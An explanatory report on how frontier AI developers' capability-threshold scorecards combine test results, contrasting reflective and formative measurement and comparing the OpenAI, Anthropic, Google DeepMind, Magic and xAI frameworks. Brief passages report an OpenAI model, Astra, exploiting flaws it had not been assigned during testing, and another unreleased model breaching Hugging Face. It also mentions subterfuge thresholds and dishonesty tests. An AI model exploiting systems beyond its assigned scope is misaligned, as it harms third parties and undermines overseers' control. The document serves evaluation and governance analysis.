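# Formative versus reflective measurement in frontier AI capability threshold scorecards

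## Threshold scorecards and the two measurement models

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which an AI developer says it will strengthen its safeguards. Developers of the most advanced ("frontier") AI models set thresholds for abilities like helping someone make a biological weapon or automating AI research. Before they release a new model, they test whether it has reached a threshold. No single test is conclusive, so they collect many results, including benchmark scores, expert ratings and trials with human participants. Each result is called an indicator, and a scorecard is the full set of indicators together with the rule for turning them into a verdict.

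Psychometrics has two accounts of how test results relate to the thing measured. In reflective measurement, one hidden property causes all the results, as a room's temperature causes the reading on every thermometer in it. In formative measurement, the results make up the quantity, as births, deaths and migration make up population change. A scorecard can follow either account, and the choice affects which tests its builder may drop and which statistics an auditor should ask for.

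### One decision, several tests

In September 2026 Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a document that reports the AI model's tests and safeguards. The company had to decide whether the AI model met either of two biological and chemical thresholds. The lower one, CB-1, concerns known weapons. An AI model meets it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential. The higher one, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. An AI model meets it if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

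The automated tests came out like this:

| Test | Threshold | Result that Anthropic would treat as notable | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | CB-1 | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | CB-1 | At least 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA fragments that evade the screening of orders | CB-1 | All five criteria for all ten pathogens, by at least one method | All five criteria for one pathogen |
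| Predicting and designing RNA sequences | CB-2 | Above the 75th percentile of human participants; a second mark is the top participant | Above the first mark |
| Predicting which altered viral shells will assemble | CB-2 | Better than a simple use of an existing protein model | Above the mark |

The evidence also included expert ratings. Biology experts who probed the AI model gave its help a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4. Two chemistry experts rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and another gave it 0.

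Anthropic wrote that it is hard to say with full confidence whether an AI model passes the CB-1 threshold, and it treated Mythos 5.1 as having passed as a precaution. It concluded that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, even though the model scored above a notable mark on both automated tests. Anthropic gave more weight to the experts' findings of weak original ideas and poor strategic judgement. It calls the automated tests necessary but not sufficient for the decision.

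The low DNA result is out of line with the others, and the numbers in the table fit two explanations. The test may have poorly measured an ability that the other tests measured correctly, in which case the result should be discounted. Or evading the screening may be one component of the threat, in which case the low result means that a component is missing.

### The reflective model

Let x_i stand for the score that an AI model gets on test i. The reflective model is then

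x_i = λ_i·η + e_i

The latent variable η (eta) is the property that nobody observes directly, here something like "ability in dangerous biology". The loading λ_i (lambda) is the number of points by which the score on test i rises, on average, when η rises by one unit. A test with a loading near zero hardly responds to the ability. The error e_i covers everything else that affects the score on test i, such as luck from run to run, a grader's mistake, or a quirk of the questions.

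*Three Cs in Measurement Models* (Bollen and Bauldry, 2011) adds a constant to this equation for each test's base level and assumes that the errors average zero and do not correlate with η. The standard version also assumes that the errors of different tests do not correlate with one another, so η is the only reason the tests move together. The idea goes back to Charles Spearman's 1904 work on intelligence. Classical test theory uses a simpler form, which *A critical review of scoring options for clinical measurement tools* writes as O = T + E, where the observed score (O) is the true score (T) plus random error (E).

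Thermometers fit the equation about as well as anything does. The temperature of the room is η, each reading is an x_i, and the readings agree because one temperature produces them all. Rigdon, Preacher and colleagues (2011), in *Avoiding measurement dogma*, use this example to show how demanding the reflective model is. If thermometers respond only to temperature and random error, someone who knows the long-run average of one has no reason to look at another. They contrast this with a depression questionnaire. A clinician who knows exactly how a patient sleeps still wants to know whether the patient is planning suicide. The two answers correlate, but one cannot replace the other, so treating them as two readings of one quantity can mislead.

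The reflective model is the natural starting point for anyone who talks about an AI model's "capabilities". *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) calls a capability a construct, meaning a theoretical quantity that, unlike height, cannot be measured directly, and treats benchmarks as its observable indicators.

### Two formative models

Formative measurement turns the arrow round, and it comes in two versions which people often confuse because the word "formative" covers both. Bollen and Bauldry avoid the word for that reason, and speak of causal indicators and composite indicators. The version with causal indicators is

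η = Σγ_i·x_i + ζ

In the formative model, the indicators x_i cause the latent variable η. Each coefficient γ_i (gamma) is the effect on η of a one-unit increase in x_i with the other indicators held constant. The disturbance term ζ (zeta) represents all causes of η other than the indicators.

Socioeconomic status is the textbook example of formative measurement. Bollen and Bauldry define it as a person's overall standing in the stratification of a society, with education, income and occupational prestige as its causes. A rise in salary raises someone's standing. The reflective equation would imply the odd conclusion that the person's standing rose first and led to the salary, job title and university degree. Inherited wealth or family connections might also affect standing, and the disturbance term ζ would include them.

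In this version, a researcher cannot estimate the effects γ_i from the indicators alone, because η is unobserved. Bollen and Bauldry show that the researcher also needs at least one observed consequence of η, such as political attitudes when η is status. With only one consequence, the researcher still cannot tell how much of the leftover variation is ζ and how much is error in measuring that consequence. A second consequence, with an error unrelated to the first, makes it possible to separate the two. A developer who wants to estimate how much each skill contributes to "ability to help build a weapon" therefore needs evidence from outside the list of skills.

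The second version is the pure composite:

C = Σw_i·x_i

This equation no longer has a disturbance term or a latent variable. C is simply what the formula yields, and the w_i are weights that somebody chose rather than effects that somebody discovered. Bollen and Bauldry give the example of population change, which they take from the marketing scholars Fornell and Bookstein. Population change is defined as births plus immigrants minus deaths and emigrants, so each weight is plus or minus one. The components of a composite need not have anything in common. Their weights may be set by convention or chosen to best predict some outcome, in which case a different outcome will usually require different weights.

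Which version applies depends on what someone means by the term. Rigdon and colleagues deny that socioeconomic status is a real entity. They argue that income and education may correlate, but not because status causes both. A statistical office could agree with them and still publish the average of three standardised figures under that name, and the result would be a composite. *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research* (Kruasom, 2026) makes the general point that the same label can justify different equations when its definition or purpose changes. Some psychometricians doubt that a formative equation counts as measurement, but the practical consequences below do not depend on that dispute.

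### What follows for the tests

Under the reflective model, dropping a test from a scorecard makes the score less precise but doesn't change what it means. The remaining tests still respond to the same η, and their relations to it and to each other do not change. But tests can differ in difficulty, and dropping the hardest one can make the scorecard worse at distinguishing between AI systems at the top of the range, where a threshold is likely to be.

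In the causal version, the effect of a dropped indicator becomes part of the error term ζ. Bollen and Bauldry give the example of a person's social interaction, built from time spent with friends, family, strangers and coworkers. Leaving out coworkers may produce a significantly different variable. It may also distort the estimated effects of the other three indicators, since they will pick up some of the missing one's effect. Dropping an indicator from a composite directly changes the quantity being measured. For example, population change without migration is a different quantity, which demographers call natural increase. The textbook chapter *Constructs* likens reflective measurement to a sample and formative measurement to a census, because a reflective measure needs only some of the possible indicators, whereas a formative one needs all the facets.

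Anthropic intends to retire its DNA test because it increasingly doubts that the results are a meaningful guide to whether the designs would work biologically. If the scorecard is reflective, dropping the test is reasonable because the remaining tests still measure the same capability. If the scorecard is formative and evading the screening is one of its components, the same doubt would justify a better test of that step, but not leaving the step out.

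The second consequence is that the reflective model restricts how tests can correlate. When all variables are scaled to have a variance of 1, the correlation between tests i and j equals λ_i·λ_j, so two tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72. Tests that all load positively on η must all correlate positively. These correlations are across many AI models that took the same tests, so they can't be calculated from one AI model's scorecard, however long it is. The formative model has no such restriction, and its indicators may correlate positively, negatively or not at all.

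Bollen and Bauldry illustrate the difference with 483 Americans' answers to a 1991 health survey. Two questions asked people to judge their health and their satisfaction with it, and the answers correlated at 0.56. Three others asked about events. Having been ill enough to see a doctor in the past year was almost uncorrelated with having been hospitalised or disabled in the four years before that (0.01), and hospitalisation or disability in the past year correlated negatively with the same in those earlier years (−0.23). The three events would be a poor set of symptoms of one underlying state, but they are acceptable as causes of how healthy people feel, which is how Bollen and Bauldry prefer to see them. Low correlations are better evidence against a single underlying state than high correlations are for one, because high correlations can also come from shared wording or a common method,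 as Kruasom points out. Benchmarks that all use multiple-choice questions might correlate for that reason alone.

Cronbach's alpha, the usual statistic for internal consistency, condenses these correlations into one number. In its standardised form it is

α = k·r̄ / (1 + (k − 1)·r̄)

where k is the number of tests and r̄ the average correlation between pairs of them. From the correlations in the health survey, alpha works out at about 0.72 for the two judgements and 0.12 for the three events. By the customs of questionnaire design the second figure is a disaster. Yet Muñoz (2025), in *A formative measurement validation methodology for survey questionnaires*, explains that alpha is a sensible check only if the items share a common cause, and strictly only if they reflect it equally well. For a formative score a low alpha is no defect. A high one may even be a nuisance, because it means that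 some indicators are redundant, and where an analyst estimates the weights from data, redundancy makes them unstable.

Using a reflective statistic such as alpha to delete indicators from a formative set does real damage. Kruasom calls this process construct drift. A researcher begins with a broad domain, removes the indicators that correlate weakly with the rest, and reports the remaining tight cluster as a reliable scale under the original name. In biology, for example, scores on written virology tests would probably correlate with each other, but a rating of original ideas might not correlate with any of them. Removing the rating to improve alpha would leave a consistent measure of virology knowledge still labeled as weapons capability.

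Finally, "error" means something different in each model. In the reflective model, errors belong to the individual tests, and averaging over more tests reduces them. If four equally good tests have independent errors, the error in their average is typically half that of a single test. The formative model's disturbance ζ does not shrink in this way, because it consists of things that the list omits. Anthropic ran eight attempts per AI model on the RNA task, which is a good way to reduce the effect of luck between runs but does not help with a skill that no test covers. The formula for a composite has no error term, although Kruasom warns against reading too much into that. The sum can be exact even when its inputs are not, as when a registry misses some births.

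### Validity and reliability

Two older terms, reliability and validity, apply to all three equations. A measurement is reliable if it is repeatable, and valid if its score supports the interpretation people want to put on it. *Position* (2025), a paper on grounding AI evaluations in a theory of capability, uses the terms similarly, calling evaluations valid if they properly measure a capability and reliable if they give replicable and consistent results.

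The Mythos 5.1 results show problems with both reliability and validity. When Anthropic updated the software for the virology questions with images, Claude Opus 5 went from leading Claude Mythos 5 by 0.59 to 0.56 to trailing it by 0.55 to 0.59. Anthropic reasonably does not regard the shifts as meaningful, but they show that a gap of a few hundredths on this test is too small to rank two AI models. The chemistry experts disagreed far more widely, and with a panel of three, the result depends a good deal on who the experts are. Both of these are reliability problems. The doubt about the DNA test concerns validity, because the test could give the same result every time and still be a poor guide to whether the designs would function.

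*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) borrows from research on human testing two ways a test can lack validity. The test may omit part of what it is meant to cover, or something irrelevant may affect the score. Refusals are an example of the second, because an AI model that declines to answer a question about pathogens scores lower without being less able. Anthropic therefore took several of its scores from an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 with the harmlessness safeguards removed. On omission, Anthropic concedes that time-limited automated tests may miss the risk from general improvements that make biological research more productive.

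*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) sorts evidence of validity into coverage of the whole domain, correlation with an outside criterion, and agreement with related measures but not with unrelated ones. The importance of each kind depends on the measurement model. Agreement among the tests themselves supports a reflective reading but is irrelevant to a formative one, whose validity depends on coverage. Rigdon and colleagues go further and call a concern for coverage inconsistent with the reflective model, since one good thermometer is enough to measure temperature. That seems right for an idealised η, but no real test responds purely to one ability, so varied content is still a useful precaution.

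### What a safety commitment depends on

A developer's promise to strengthen safeguards above a threshold means different things under the different models. In a reflective scorecard, the ability exists whether or not anyone tests for it or the tests find it. *Depicting patient-reported outcome measures within directed acyclic graphs* begins its comparison of the two approaches with this difference. An AI model may therefore be above the threshold while its score is below, leaving it without the intended safeguards even if everybody followed the procedure. Rigdon and colleagues describe a cheesemaker whose batches kept failing until she happened to drop her thermometer into boiling water and saw that it misread the boiling point. She could discover the fault because the water's temperature did not depend on the thermometer's reading. With a pure composite, if the threshold is a certain value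 of C, an AI model with a lower C is below the threshold by definition, and only bad inputs or bad arithmetic can make the score wrong. A critic can still argue that the developer chose the wrong tests or weights for preventing harm. The causal version is closer to the reflective model here because η is more than the list of its causes, so a score computed from that list can misrepresent it.

An auditor will want different evidence for each kind of scorecard. They can challenge a reflective scorecard by running another test of the same ability or by trying harder to elicit it. To challenge a composite, they need to argue about what the formula should contain. Replacing a test between one AI model and the next can be a legitimate improvement to a reflective scorecard, but in a composite it changes what the developer has committed to, and the developer should say so. Anthropic's hesitation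 over CB-1 suggests that passing this threshold involves more than the scores. Otherwise, a company that had all the scores would know whether an AI model had passed.

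## What the published frameworks say they measure

Developers set out their thresholds in public documents, usually called safety frameworks or policies. The wording determines what the test results are supposed to be evidence of, so a builder or auditor should read it before looking at any scores. The documents rarely explain in one place what the tests are meant to measure. OpenAI's and Anthropic's run to about twenty pages or more, mostly on safeguards and governance, and an important qualification may be in a footnote.

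### Four questions for the text

A capability threshold's definition might describe an ability of the AI model, what people could achieve with the model's help, the risk that remains after safeguards, or just a score on a test. Many definitions also include a comparison, such as help beyond what a search engine provides, and the baseline is part of what the threshold means.

Some developers name the tests they use as indicators, others list kinds of evidence, and others leave the choice of indicators open until the AI model exists.

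The third question is how a framework combines several indicators into one verdict, which is its aggregation rule. Words like "any", "or" and "holistic" help identify this rule. A framework may have separate rules for combining domains such as biology and cybersecurity, the conditions within one definition, and the tests of one condition. A developer can state exactly how domains combine but be vague about how the tests of a condition do.

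Finally, the decision maker's role depends on the kind of rule. If the rule is a fixed formula, the decision maker only has to check the arithmetic. If it requires judgement, the decision maker is part of the measuring instrument, like the examiner in an essay exam, and a different person might reach a different result.

The answers fit into one sentence:

*AI model M has reached threshold T, which means P, because decision maker D combined indicators x₁, …, xₙ by rule f and found the result sufficient.*

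If the text leaves a slot empty, the auditor should write "unspecified" rather than fill it in from what the developer did last time. The slots to compare are P and f. If P is simply a value of f(x₁, …, xₙ), the test results define the threshold. Otherwise, the developer needs an argument that connects the results to P.

### Thresholds that are test scores

Magic, a start-up that builds AI for programming, published the simplest example in its *AGI Readiness Policy* of July 2024. If an AI model's accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a public benchmark of programming problems, exceeded 50% at the end of a training run, Magic promised to adopt a full system of dangerous-capability tests and planned safeguards before releasing the model or developing it much further.

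All four slots are easy to fill. The threshold is a score, there is one indicator, nothing needs combining, and anyone who can run the benchmark can check the verdict. This is a pure composite, or index. Magic chose the benchmark because it expected coding scores to give early warning of more general ability, but the promise depended on the score alone, so an AI model at 49% would not have triggered it even if the model were excellent at virology.

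xAI, the developer of Grok, also used numbers in its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025. One condition for deployment was a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether an AI model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Another was that the AI model should answer fewer than one in twenty restricted queries. Both are as checkable as Magic's trigger, but they concern how an AI model behaves and how well its safeguards hold. A far more capable successor could get the same two scores. They are deployment criteria, and an auditor should not enter them in a scorecard as capability thresholds.

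### OpenAI's changing levels

The word "scorecard" itself appears in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). OpenAI tracked four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. Each received a level of low, medium, high or critical, once for the AI model without safeguards and once with them. Writing R_c for the level in category c with safeguards in place, the rule for release was

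release only if max(R_1, R_2, R_3, R_4) ≤ medium

OpenAI did not define an overall score, but its commitments applied as soon as the rating in any one category rose, so the highest rating was decisive. Its stated reason was that abilities in different domains do not necessarily improve at the same rate. The company would continue to develop a model only if its highest rating was "high" or below.

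OpenAI's document does not explain how to combine the tests within a category into a level such as "low" or "medium", and OpenAI called its levels speculative. The document includes a template with 21 sample entries that use letters in place of numbers. One entry would compare how often biologists with doctorates succeed in writing instructions for developing a biological agent when they have a search engine alone or a search engine plus GPT. An entry under persuasion gives the share of users who employed OpenAI's models for political persuasion, which is a fact about the users.

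In the first version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the score that governed release measured risk after safeguards. Two equally capable AI models could have received different scores because one was better at refusing requests. The second version (2025) assesses what a model can do in a Capabilities Report and its protections in a separate Safeguards Report. It also drops the low and medium levels, which had played no part in OpenAI's operations. High now means a capability that significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and Critical means one that opens a qualitatively new route. Severe harm means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

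The two versions share the labels "high" and "critical", but the same ability can fall under different ones:

| What the AI model can do | Level in 2023 | Level in 2025, on this ability alone |
|---|---|---|
| Help existing experts create a known biological threat | Medium | None |
| Help an expert develop a novel threat that is not highly dangerous | High | None |
| Enable anyone to create a known biological threat | Critical | High |
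| Find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, but not in all software | High | Critical |
| Persuade people as effectively as a country-wide change agent | High | Outside the framework |
| Survive and replicate profitably with minimal instruction | Critical | None; OpenAI moved it to a research list |

A statement like "no OpenAI model has reached High" means little unless it names the version of the framework. Between versions, OpenAI made the Critical level easier to reach in cybersecurity and harder to reach in biology. It also removed persuasion, so a clean scorecard no longer covers that risk. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and was better handled through usage rules.

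One of OpenAI's five criteria for tracking a category is that OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for harm. This is sensible for anyone who has to run tests, but it means a danger can be left off the scorecard because it is hard to measure.

OpenAI's 2025 definition of High in biology and chemistry is about people as much as the AI model. The model must give "novices", meaning anyone with a basic technical background in the field, meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Uplift is the difference between what people achieve with an AI model and what they achieve with the tools they would otherwise have. It depends on the baseline, so the same model provides less uplift if its users already have good alternatives. Fixing the baseline at 2021 stops the threshold from drifting upwards as ordinary tools improve.

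OpenAI divides its indicators into scalable evaluations and deep dives. Scalable evaluations are automated tests that measure "proxies" for the threshold. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance that suggests the model may have crossed the capability threshold. Deep dives are slower and include expert probing, outside assessments and laboratory studies. OpenAI also uses biological tests as indicators for the whole biological and chemical category, because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. That is a reason to test biology first, but it does not show that biology scores are a good guide to chemistry, which would require the two abilities to rise together.

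The test results inform the verdict, which also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, can find that the AI model has or has not crossed the capability threshold, or ask for a deep dive. If all the automated results stay below their indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that the AI model lacks the capability, but it does not have to. The group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees those decisions. The group therefore uses the indicative thresholds to decide where to look, which makes them weaker than Magic's 50% threshold.

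The Critical level for cybersecurity came into use in 2026. An AI model meets it if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, from minor to severe, in many well-defended critical systems in real use. A model also meets it if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. In August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, an AI model in development. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the level.

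That post is good practice for the four questions because its definition is exact and its evidence is mixed. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether an AI model can develop exploits from known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, a problem called contamination, so it built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, a JavaScript engine. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. During that test, Astra also found two flaws it hadn't been assigned and used them in an attack. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser's protections and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

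The definition concerns unknown flaws, so the perfect score is only indirect evidence that it has been met. The two accidental discoveries are much more direct evidence, although no list of tests drawn up in advance would have included them. The definition also requires "many" critical systems, while the post describes successes against a browser, its engine and an operating system. Concluding "many" from these requires a judgement, perhaps an easy one given how widely such software is used. OpenAI wrote that its investigation as a whole led to the conclusion and gave no formula.

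By then the company had decided to replace the text. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, announced an approach that would extend beyond the current framework. The announcement also followed a breach of the AI company Hugging Face by another unreleased OpenAI model. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that most of the framework dates from 2023. That is a fair description of its structure of categories and levels, but OpenAI had already changed much of the wording, as the table above shows.

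Later posts concentrate on the safety of the whole development process. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI aspires to make this documentation a safety case, a comprehensive argument from evidence about risk, as used in aviation and nuclear power, but was still working on a framework for it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides the safeguards into stages: containment during research, alignment testing and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. A safety case would still need evidence about capability, but the measurement claim would become one premise in a longer argument, where an auditor would have to find it.

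### Anthropic's move from set tests to arguments

Anthropic began with more specific rules. Its September 2023 policy relied on evaluations specified in advance, which the board had to approve. The company had to test every three months, use 1% of compute to draw out a model's full abilities, and keep a sixfold "buffer" between the tested model and the danger level as a safety margin for further scaling.

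The second question mattered in the first year, when Anthropic's staff replaced the policy's placeholder tasks for testing autonomy with tasks that they thought gave a stronger test of the same standard, work that takes an expert two to eight hours. In its online version history, Anthropic (2026) counts this among the cases where it fell short of the letter of the policy, because the text could be read as requiring a policy change first. The new tasks were an improvement if the commitment concerned the ability to do work of that length, but if it concerned the named tasks, the staff had changed the commitment without amending the policy.

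In October 2024, Anthropic dropped prespecified evaluations and instead required an affirmative case that an AI model was sufficiently far from each threshold. The company argued that tests fixed in advance may miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. It also removed the sixfold buffer because the science of evaluation could not support a confident figure. These are good reasons, and the change also put the burden of proof on the developer, but outsiders can no longer look up in the policy which test result would count as crossing a threshold.

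Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. In it, the company writes that it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that an AI model has passed a threshold. It asks for a strong argument for safety, and concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

The thresholds describe what an AI model makes possible. Much of the definition of the novel weapons threshold, CB-2 in the Mythos 5.1 decision, is in its footnotes. The relevant weapons are those that could cause events at least as bad as COVID-19. A well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and the "small number" of specialists whom the AI model would replace might be hundreds. The baseline is a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI's baseline for biology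 is the tools of 2021, so the two companies' biological thresholds differ in their baselines as well as in whom the AI model helps.

A third threshold concerns misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings. It requires moderate skill at autonomous work and subterfuge, but also that people rely heavily on the system and give it extensive access to sensitive assets. Anthropic accordingly heads the column "Capability or usage threshold". An AI model could cross this threshold without changing if a company gave it more access. No capability test could detect such a crossing, so a scorecard needs to include facts about deployment among its indicators. The fourth threshold, on automated research, also includes a factor outside the AI model, the pace of AI progress.

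Anthropic's policy contains no formula for combining evidence. The company's experts draft a Risk Report, which sets out the test results and other evidence and discusses whether AI models have crossed the thresholds. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, receive the report after approval. Their approval is needed only if a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk from other developers.

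Anthropic must get an external review of a Risk Report if the report covers an AI model above the automated-research threshold and its public version omits important information. The trust can request a review in other cases. About once a year, a third party also checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy changed the consequences of crossing a threshold. The policy now lists the company's own plans alongside more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to meet alone. Three of the four updates between February and July also changed or clarified the wording of a capability threshold, for automated research in April and July and for novel weapons in May. Verdicts on novel weapons from March and September 2026 therefore use different definitions,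 and an auditor who compares them needs both texts.

### Alert thresholds at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version) separates the danger level from the test result that signals it. It defines critical capability levels, at which an AI model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody takes protective measures. For example, the first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats concerns uplift to actors with low to medium resources that leads to additional expected harm on a severe scale.

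Google DeepMind runs early-warning evaluations, each with an alert threshold set low enough to trigger before the AI model reaches the critical level, allowing for the time until the next round of tests. In 2025, the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for its first cybersecurity level but not the level itself.

This arrangement has two cut-offs to check. An alert threshold is a pattern of test results, which an outsider with the tests could verify. The critical level is a claim about harm in the world, and checking it takes further assessment and the judgement of the company's governance bodies. The alert threshold is meant to sit below the critical level to leave a safety margin, but the framework does not give the alerts as numbers, so an outside reader can't work out how large that margin is.

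### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Developers choose the tests and cut-offs themselves and may use several tiers. New York's RAISE Act largely follows the Californian approach. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way of showing compliance with the AI Act, is a little more demanding. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached.

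OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how one company puts these duties into writing. OpenAI (2026) announced it in May as a description of the company's practices for regulators, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. The new framework has three tiers each for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and for loss of control. OpenAI calls the cyber tiers "measurable thresholds", but each is a verbal description with some examples. If that satisfies the code, a "measurable" threshold needs a description that evidence can bear on, but not a number.

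The second and third biological tiers repeat the definitions of High and Critical almost word for word. Yet the harm they are supposed to guard against is much smaller, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, compared with thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in the Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI derived the capability level from the severity of the harm, one would expect the smaller harm to have a lower capability threshold. An auditor should ask which of the two harms the definitions were written for. OpenAI also brings back manipulation as a category, a year after removing persuasion from the Preparedness Framework, but gives it no tiers. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing before release.

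The same document contains OpenAI's clearest statement of what its tests can establish. Some evaluations can help rule out that an AI model has reached a threshold, but passing them does not prove that it has. Such a rule-out test relies on the assumption that every AI model with the dangerous capability would pass it. If that is true, a model that fails lacks the capability, but a model that passes may or may not have it.

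The inference is valid, but it depends on the first premise, which OpenAI weakens by treating the result of any single attempt to draw out an AI model's abilities as a lower bound. A model might fail because the testers did not get the best out of it, in which case the failure shows only that the model did not pass with the tools and prompts they used. To rule out the capability, a scorecard also needs evidence that a determined attacker would not do much better than the testers.

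### The frameworks compared

For the three large developers, the table's last column is usually easier to fill in from the text than the column before it. An auditor can find out who signed a verdict, but usually can't find out which change in the results would have reversed it.

| Framework | What the threshold is about | Indicators | How they combine | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic, July 2024 | A score above 50% on LiveCodeBench | One named benchmark | Nothing to combine | Anyone can check the score |
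| xAI, August 2025 | Dishonesty and answers to restricted queries, not capability | MASK and a set of restricted queries | A separate limit for each | The company, against stated numbers |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Risk in four categories, before and after safeguards | Sample tests without numbers | One high category is enough to block release; no rule within a category | Company leadership; the board can reverse |
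| OpenAI, April 2025 | Capabilities that increase or create routes to severe harm | Automated tests with indicative thresholds, and deep dives | Holistic judgement | Safety Advisory Group assesses; leadership decides on its recommendations |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | What the AI model enables, and in some cases its use or the pace of progress | Not specified in advance | A written argument from all the evidence | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
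| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Capability levels with a heightened risk of severe harm | Early-warning tests with alert thresholds | An alert leads to further assessment | Internal governance bodies |

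## How to tell which measurement model a scorecard assumes

A framework may define a threshold clearly but leave unclear whether the test results reflect one underlying ability or combine to make up a threat. Marketing researchers had a similar problem with customer surveys, and the questions they developed apply to AI scorecards with little change.

### Four questions about the indicators

Jarvis, MacKenzie and Podsakoff (2003), in *A Critical Review of Construct Indicators and Measurement Model Misspecification in Marketing*, developed conceptual criteria for telling the two models apart. For a scorecard, they come down to four questions:

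1. Would a change in the quantity of interest change the indicators, or would a change in the indicators change the quantity?
2. Could one indicator replace another without changing what the scorecard is about?
3. Must the indicators rise and fall together?
4. Do the indicators have the same causes and the same effects?

In a reflective scorecard, the quantity changes the indicators, and the answer to the other three questions is yes. In a formative scorecard, the indicators change the quantity, and the answer to each of the other three questions can be yes or no.

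The answers depend on how someone defines the quantity. In *Confusing Reflective & Formative Scales*, Jarvis gives the example of job satisfaction, which has two legitimate definitions. If it means an overall positive attitude to the job, statements like "I like my job" are reflective measures. If it means a combination of attitudes to pay, hours, colleagues and so on, separate questions about each one are formative measures.

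The direction of causation matters most because it distinguishes the two models. Whether the indicators correlate is weaker evidence. Edwards (2011), in *The Fallacy of Formative Measurement*, warns researchers against concluding that indicators are formative because they barely correlate, since they may just be bad reflective indicators. A developer whose biology tests disagree could make the same mistake, and would then have an excuse for keeping tests that measure nothing well.

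If the answers to the four questions contradict one another, Jarvis suspects that the researcher hasn't defined the quantity properly. She also insists that researchers should base the choice of model on theory rather than fit statistics. Van Bork, Wijsen and Rhemtulla (2017) point out in *Toward a Causal Interpretation of the Common Factor Model* that observational data can still refute the hypothesis of a common cause, but can never verify it, because other causal structures could produce the same correlations.

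Researchers disagree about how often people choose the wrong model. According to a post for the Office of Scale Research, Jarvis and colleagues classed almost 30% of the constructs in their review of marketing research as misspecified, mostly formative constructs modelled as reflective. In *Reconsidering the implications of formative versus reflective measurement model misspecification*, Aguirre-Urreta, Rönkkö and Marakas (2023) use two simulation studies to argue that such errors can't be widespread in their own field, information systems, because a formative construct modelled as reflective would fail the routine checks and not be published. Even if they are right, those checks don't protect a scorecard for a single AI model.

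### Training on one test

To settle the direction of causation, Bollen and Bauldry recommend imagining a change in the latent variable and considering whether all the indicators would change too, then imagining a change in one indicator and considering whether the latent variable would change. For AI, a more concrete version is to consider whether the quantity of interest should change if a developer trains a model on one test from the scorecard and nothing else.

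That depends on what the training improves. The AI model may have memorised leaked answers, or it may have learned a skill that the test requires. *Formative Constructs as Tailored Aggregates* (Larroulet Philippi, 2026) draws a similar distinction for hunger. Time since the last meal causes hunger, but the written record of that time does not, so falsifying the record would not make an animal hungrier.

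| What the training improves | Reflective quantity | Quantity with causal indicators | Composite of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score, through leaked answers | Stays the same | Stays the same | Rises |
| A skill that only this test needs | Stays the same | Rises | Rises |
| An ability that all the tests need | Rises | Rises, through its components | Rises |

Suppose leaked answers raise the score on one of five tests from 0.6 to 0.9. In the reflective equation, the whole gain belongs to the error e_i and η has not moved, so the resulting 0.06 rise in the average of the five tests is also error. But if the threshold is a value of the average, the AI model really has moved closer to it. Leaked answers could have triggered Magic's promise in this way, and the rule would not have let the company discount the result.

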